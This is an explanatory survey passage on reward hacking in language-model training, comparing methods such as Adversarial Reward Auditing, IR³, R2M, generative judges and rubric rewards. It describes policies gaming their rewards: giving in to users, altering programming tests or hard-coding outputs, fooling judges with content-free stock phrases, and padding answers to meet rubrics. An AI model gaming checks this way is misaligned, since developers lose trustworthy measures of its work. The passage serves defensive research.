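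This approach doesn't require anyone to name the feature beforehand, but it relies on disagreement between reward models and so shares the weakness of ensembles. In tests by Beigi and colleagues, Adv-RM reduced how often the model gave in to users to 47.6%, only slightly better than an ordinary ensemble, though it preserved more of the model's helpfulness. They attribute the limited gain to biases that both reward models had learned from the same data, so comparing the two didn't reveal the mistakes. The search also requires training another policy, and a reward model repaired once may still have weaknesses that the main policy finds later.

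### Looking for exploitation inside the reward model

Two answers can get the same score for different reasons, and the reward model's internal activations may still show the difference. Beigi and colleagues use this in Adversarial Reward Auditing, which trains two networks against each other while the reward model stays fixed.

The first network, called the Hacker, is a policy trained to earn high scores without being detected. The second, the Auditor, reads the reward model's activations for an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is genuinely good. Its positive examples are answers that people preferred in the original data and that the researchers also checked against the known standards for each task. Its negative examples come from the Hacker.

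A high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be a good one, so the method needs a way to select likely exploits. For each prompt, it takes the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected answers in the original data. This difference gives a direction in which answers to that prompt improve. Let C measure how well the Hacker's answer follows this direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Let G be the amount by which its score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The method ranks the Hacker's answers by

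(1 − C) · G.

Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer rates only 0.2 and is probably a real improvement. If C is 0.2, it rates 1.6 and becomes a likely negative example.

The researchers then train the main policy on the reward

r · a^γ,

where a is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, and γ controls how severely the method punishes suspicion. The Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. Multiplication works as intended only for positive scores, since shrinking a negative score towards zero raises it. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so developers have to choose the zero point carefully.

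The table below shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column comes from programming tasks in which the policy could earn its reward by writing the expected outputs into its program or altering the tests.

| Training method | Gave in to a user who was wrong | Helpfulness | Cheated on programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
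| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The comparison between the last two rows matters most, because both methods use answers that the Hacker found. Using the Auditor during training worked better than adding those answers to the reward model's data, and it barely reduced helpfulness. The same was true of two other models with 7 billion parameters. But all the results are based on automatic metrics and judgements by language models, and the Auditor's developers also chose the settings for the competing methods.

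The Auditor's accuracy is also unclear. On average, it rated a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82% of the time. In a separate analysis, it misclassified between 4% and 9% of both genuine answers and exploits. Error rates that low would imply a ranking accuracy of at least 85%, so the two results must come from different sets of answers, and the second set may have been easier.

The Auditor stays fixed while the main policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand that training because the Hacker has already tried to evade it, but a longer or stronger run could still find gaps. An Auditor trained on exploits involving flattery or length did little better than chance at detecting cheating on programming tests, so developers would need examples of quite different exploits. The method takes its positive examples from human judgements, so it also inherits their mistakes,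 and Beigi and colleagues say it cannot fix faults in the preference data.

### Reconstructing the reward after training

Developers sometimes discover exploitation only after a policy has been trained, or have no access to the reward model used to train it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover what such a policy learned to pursue. They collect answers to the same prompts from the policy before and after training, then train a new network to pick out one answer by the trained policy when it is mixed with four by the original. To succeed, the network must give higher scores to whatever training made more common, so it serves as a reconstruction of the reward.

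A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks each score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active for any answer. The researchers mark the features that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual in a small set of known exploits. For a policy with a length bias, they found 22 such features, which corresponded to elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists. They then retrain the policy on the reconstructed reward, with the marked features removed or turned into a penalty.

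In an experiment with a gold model, the policy's proxy score exceeded its gold score by 1.86 points under ordinary PPO. A KL penalty reduced the gap to 1.42, and the best version of IR³ reduced it to 0.41. The gold score also rose, from 3.52 to 4.38, so the gap didn't shrink just because the proxy score fell. In another experiment, the policy's refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusal rate for harmful ones rose slightly.

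The reconstruction seems accurate enough for this purpose. When the researchers trained a new policy on it, GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers to those of the original trained policy about 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from identical policies. These experiments mostly used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and no human judged the repaired policies.

IR³ needs between about 100 and 500 known exploits, so someone must first notice the problem and collect examples. It also requires a reconstruction, a decomposition and usually another round of reinforcement learning after a run has already gone wrong. A version that fine-tunes the policy on its own cleanest answers achieved about 80% of the improvement with half the computation.

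### Updating the reward model from the policy's activations

Huang and colleagues propose R2M, a cheaper alternative to collecting fresh comparisons. R2M feeds the policy's activations for each answer into the reward model. A small added component combines these with the reward model's usual representation of the text, giving the activations more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this component and the final scoring layer.

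The retraining uses no new human labels. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the method treats the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It then applies the Bradley–Terry loss and a second loss that spreads the scores apart when they have become nearly equal.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M reportedly raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5% and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%. When the researchers replaced the policy's activations with random noise, the win rate fell to 25.4%, so the activations seem to contain useful information. R2M needed little extra computation.

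However, the method takes its labels from the reward model's own scores, which is a serious weakness. If the reward model overrates an answer, that answer is likely to score highest in its group, so the method labels it as preferred and trains the reward model to rate it even higher relative to the others. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss that spreads the scores won't amplify mistakes on average, but they assume that errors are random and cancel out, whereas a policy exploits errors that consistently favour the same kind of answer.

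*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a broader version of this danger, in which a policy and its reward model adapt to each other without outside information. They can settle on the same shortcuts, and the rising scores will look like progress. The survey cites a system that trained on its own judgements and often failed to develop a reliable evaluator without human preference data. R2M begins with a reward model trained on human judgements, which may prevent this for a while. Huang and colleagues' main tests used 51,200 sampled answers, too few to show whether the protection would last in a much longer run.

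## Reward models that write out their judgement

When a reward model returns only a number, such as 2.3, a developer can't tell whether the score reflects a correct fact or a tidy list. Many newer reward models are language models that keep their ordinary last layer. They read the prompt and the answers, write an assessment, and end with a verdict. A short program extracts the verdict, and the training algorithm uses it as the reward.

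People can read a written assessment and check it against the answer. Developers can change the standard by editing an instruction, without collecting new comparisons. They can also combine several assessments of a difficult case, because the text varies from one sample to the next, whereas a single-number model returns the same score every time.

### From principles to a vote

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, DeepSeek-GRM (short for "generative reward model"), built on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Given a prompt and one or more answers, it first writes principles that suit them, such as accuracy for a question about geography. It then writes a critique of each answer against those principles and scores it with a whole number from 1 to 10.

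The system repeats this several times, shuffling the answers each time in case the judge favours a position, and adds up the scores. Four samples for the question about Reno and Los Angeles might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Sample | Main principle | Reno answer | Los Angeles answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | Use of evidence | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | Clarity of explanation | 5 | 9 |
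| 4 | Helpfulness | 7 | 7 |
| Total | | 29 | 27 |

Adding up also makes the scores finer. One sample allows ten values, while 32 samples allow any total from 32 to 320.

Some assessments are poor, so a second network, the meta reward model, estimates how likely each one is to be right. It is an ordinary single-number model that scores assessments instead of answers. The system keeps the half rated highest and adds up only their scores. If it dropped samples 3 and 4, the Reno answer would win 17 to 11.

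Removing the principles lowered DeepSeek-GRM's average score on reward-model benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5. But the principles a model writes for itself don't necessarily help. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time with no principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% when given only principles that had already led to correct verdicts.

### Where human labels enter

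DeepSeek-GRM learned to judge in two stages. The researchers first had an existing DeepSeek model assess each set of answers three times. They discarded assessments that gave the highest score to the wrong answer, and sets that were too easy because the model judged them correctly all three times. They also collected assessments that the model wrote after being told which answer was best, though these sometimes left out the real reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM then learned to imitate the remaining 186,000 or so assessments, mixed with over a million general instructions.

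The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 items. The judge received a reward of +1 if it gave its highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. Training needed an unusually strong KL penalty, because with a weak one the judge tended to collapse on some types of question and become biased towards others.

The labels came from several preference datasets. Some record human choices, but UltraFeedback consists of AI feedback, part of which the team relabelled because its quality was poor. For maths problems, a program checked the answers. Human judgement therefore helps determine which verdict counts as correct, much as it does for a Bradley–Terry model, but nobody marked the critiques. If raters preferred a flattering answer, the judge was rewarded for choosing it, whatever reasons it wrote down, so a sensible critique is weak evidence that the judge has learned a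 sensible standard.

### The same data, with and without an assessment

Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model on the same base model with all the compatible data. That makes for a fairly clean comparison on four sets of benchmark items:

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry model | DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments filtered by the meta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
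| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, verifiable correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

Written assessments scored higher on average, but the single-number model won on two of the four sets, and DeepSeek-GRM's lead in the average depends heavily on RMB. The written assessments did worse on answers with a verifiable result, where reasoning ought to help most. The researchers suggest that the single-number model picks up hidden features of the answers, while a judge that writes must be able to do the reasoning. Giving the judge a reference answer reduced the problem.

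More samples can replace a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 unfiltered votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one assessment from a 671-billion-parameter model that had received similar training. But if an assessment takes 500 tokens, 32 of them take 16,000, and training a policy requires rewards for millions of answers. Liu and colleagues name this extra computation as an obstacle to using such judges in reinforcement learning, which they left to future work. Their results therefore come only from benchmarks, which predict a trained policy's quality poorly.

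### Instructions, human labels and AI labels

A developer can also skip training a judge and instead tell a chat model how to grade. GPT-4o, used this way, averaged 71.3 on the four benchmarks above, more than DeepSeek-GRM with one assessment. An instructed judge still depends indirectly on human judgements, because the chat model's developer normally used them to tune it. But those judgements were about what makes a good chatbot, and may not cover the task the judge is grading.

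AI-generated labels came before judges that write long critiques. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of principles and had a language model use them to choose the less harmful of two answers. They trained an ordinary single-number reward model on those choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. People influenced the harmlessness labels mainly through the wording of the principles. DeepSeek-GRM instead writes new principles for each prompt, which makes it more flexible but gives people less direct control over the standard it applies.

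According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a policy trained on AI labels pursues an approximation of another model's approximation of what people value. It can learn the supervising model's blind spots and preferences in wording. Language models can also favour writing that resembles their own, which is a particular risk when the policy and the judge come from the same model family.

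### Grading against a rubric

Asking for a mark out of ten leaves the judge to decide what matters. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave it a separate list of criteria for every prompt. A language model wrote each list, usually from a reference answer, and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

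sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights.

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table contains shortened versions of the published criteria, the weights from the experiments, and two invented answers.

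| Criterion | Weight | Short answer with the dose | Longer answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why only part is corrected at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
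| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68 |

The longer answer wins although it never says how much to give. The judge made no mistake here, and each criterion is reasonable.

Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole list and asked for one overall score, which worked better than the weighted sum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the criteria.

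| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |

Criteria helped, and a model given a good reference answer wrote them about as well as people did. Expert knowledge still mattered, but the reference answer could supply it. Weighting the criteria made little difference, since a version without the importance labels scored slightly higher than the full rubric (38.8% against 37.2%).

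However, HealthBench is also a rubric, and GPT-4o-mini both awarded the rewards in training and graded the main tests. A policy that had learned to satisfy criteria as GPT-4o-mini applies them would score well in both training and the tests. The paper also reports a relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which don't have this weakness, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

### Answers without content

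Some judges accept answers that contain no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared each answer with a correct reference answer and replied yes or no. The judge kept accepting the policy's answers even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, many of them only a stock phrase for introducing a solution.

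The researchers then tested ten empty answers, either punctuation or stock openings, on several judges that had been given the right answer. On a set of questions from many subjects, the Qwen judge accepted the empty answers 51% of the time on average, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted them 66% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted less than 1%, though o1 accepted one of them about 11% of the time on another set. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't carry over to current judges.

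Even a moderate acceptance rate can be dangerous in training. The Qwen judge accepted one opening phrase 70% of the time, so a policy that solves 40% of its problems would get more reward by writing that phrase than by trying to solve them. If the verdicts are independent, voting makes this worse, because a majority of five would accept the phrase about 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that majority votes and written reasoning didn't reliably protect judges and sometimes increased errors. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge compared only the two answers, helped considerably.

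They also repaired a judge with extra training data. They took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it incorrect, and added these to 160,000 existing examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the empty answers on the first set, and its verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90). A larger version accepted some of the empty answers about 5% of the time on another set. So once developers know about an exploit of this kind, they can fix it with relatively little extra training data.

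An earlier 7-billion-parameter judge was trained on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts but largely avoided its fault, accepting the empty answers only 0.1% of the time on the first set. Its training examples probably included few such answers, so it had little chance to copy the mistake.

### Full marks for a worse answer

Rubrics can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria miss something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same criteria.

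The researchers measured misreading as the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria, counted since the last check, that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often choose weaker judges.

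Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

A better judge didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. When the three strong models used the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding faults or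 on whether claims were true.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the HealthBench score under criteria written for each case. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

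| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the paper's own method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum wrote answers four times as long as the original model's. In one case that called for an ambulance, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before it said to phone for one. Shorter answers were still not as appropriate as the original model's, and a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

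Grouping works because meeting an easy criterion no longer earns credit by itself. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric put the formula and the dose in one group, the two criteria on overcorrection in another, and the rest in a third. The short answer would still get 0.38, but the longer one would drop from 0.68 to 0.30. ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

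But the sum explains at most part of the loss. A version of ProRubric that put all the criteria in a single group, so that there was nothing to add up, reached only 36.9, 17 points below the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that missing criteria could account for much of the remaining loss. The medical examples themselves aren't the problem, because a model that imitated answers from the same dataset reached 66.3.

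The damage also depended on the subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

None of these experiments had people compare the final answers. This gap matters most clearly in science, where two language models, given no rubric, compared answers from before and after training and reached opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answers in 1% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90%. In medicine, both usually preferred the original model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. A judge related to the one used in training also found a smaller loss of appropriateness than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, so developers who check a policy with such a judge will tend to underestimate the harm.

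Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at every step, so the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. It also checks the policy every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another family and counts the criteria that only the training judge accepts. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. It stopped shrinking within about 100 steps of the peak in the strong judges' scores, while the weak judges' scores kept rising almost to the end. The measure tracks quality as the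 rubric defines it, so it can't detect problems with aspects of quality that the rubric leaves out.

### Learned rewards and automatic checks in late 2026

Developers have largely moved away from learned rewards where a program can check the result. In 2025, the DeepSeek-R1 team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, and instead rewarded answers that passed automatic checks. A program can compare a maths answer with the known result, or run unit tests on code. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, reinforcement learning has improved language models most in maths and code.

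Automatic checks also have flaws. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a check of the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A policy can also pass weak unit tests with a wrong program. Many correct answers vary too much in wording for a simple program to recognise them. Developers then often use a language model to compare the answer with a reference answer, as Zhao and colleagues did, but this reintroduces a judge that the policy can exploit.

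Developers still use learned rewards for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1 and style in Grok 4.1. They now use rubrics for many tasks that fall between these and the tasks a program can check, such as medical advice and open-ended science questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that found that using automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Other researchers use rubrics on maths problems to penalise faulty steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

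The largest developers disclose little about how they divide training between these rewards.
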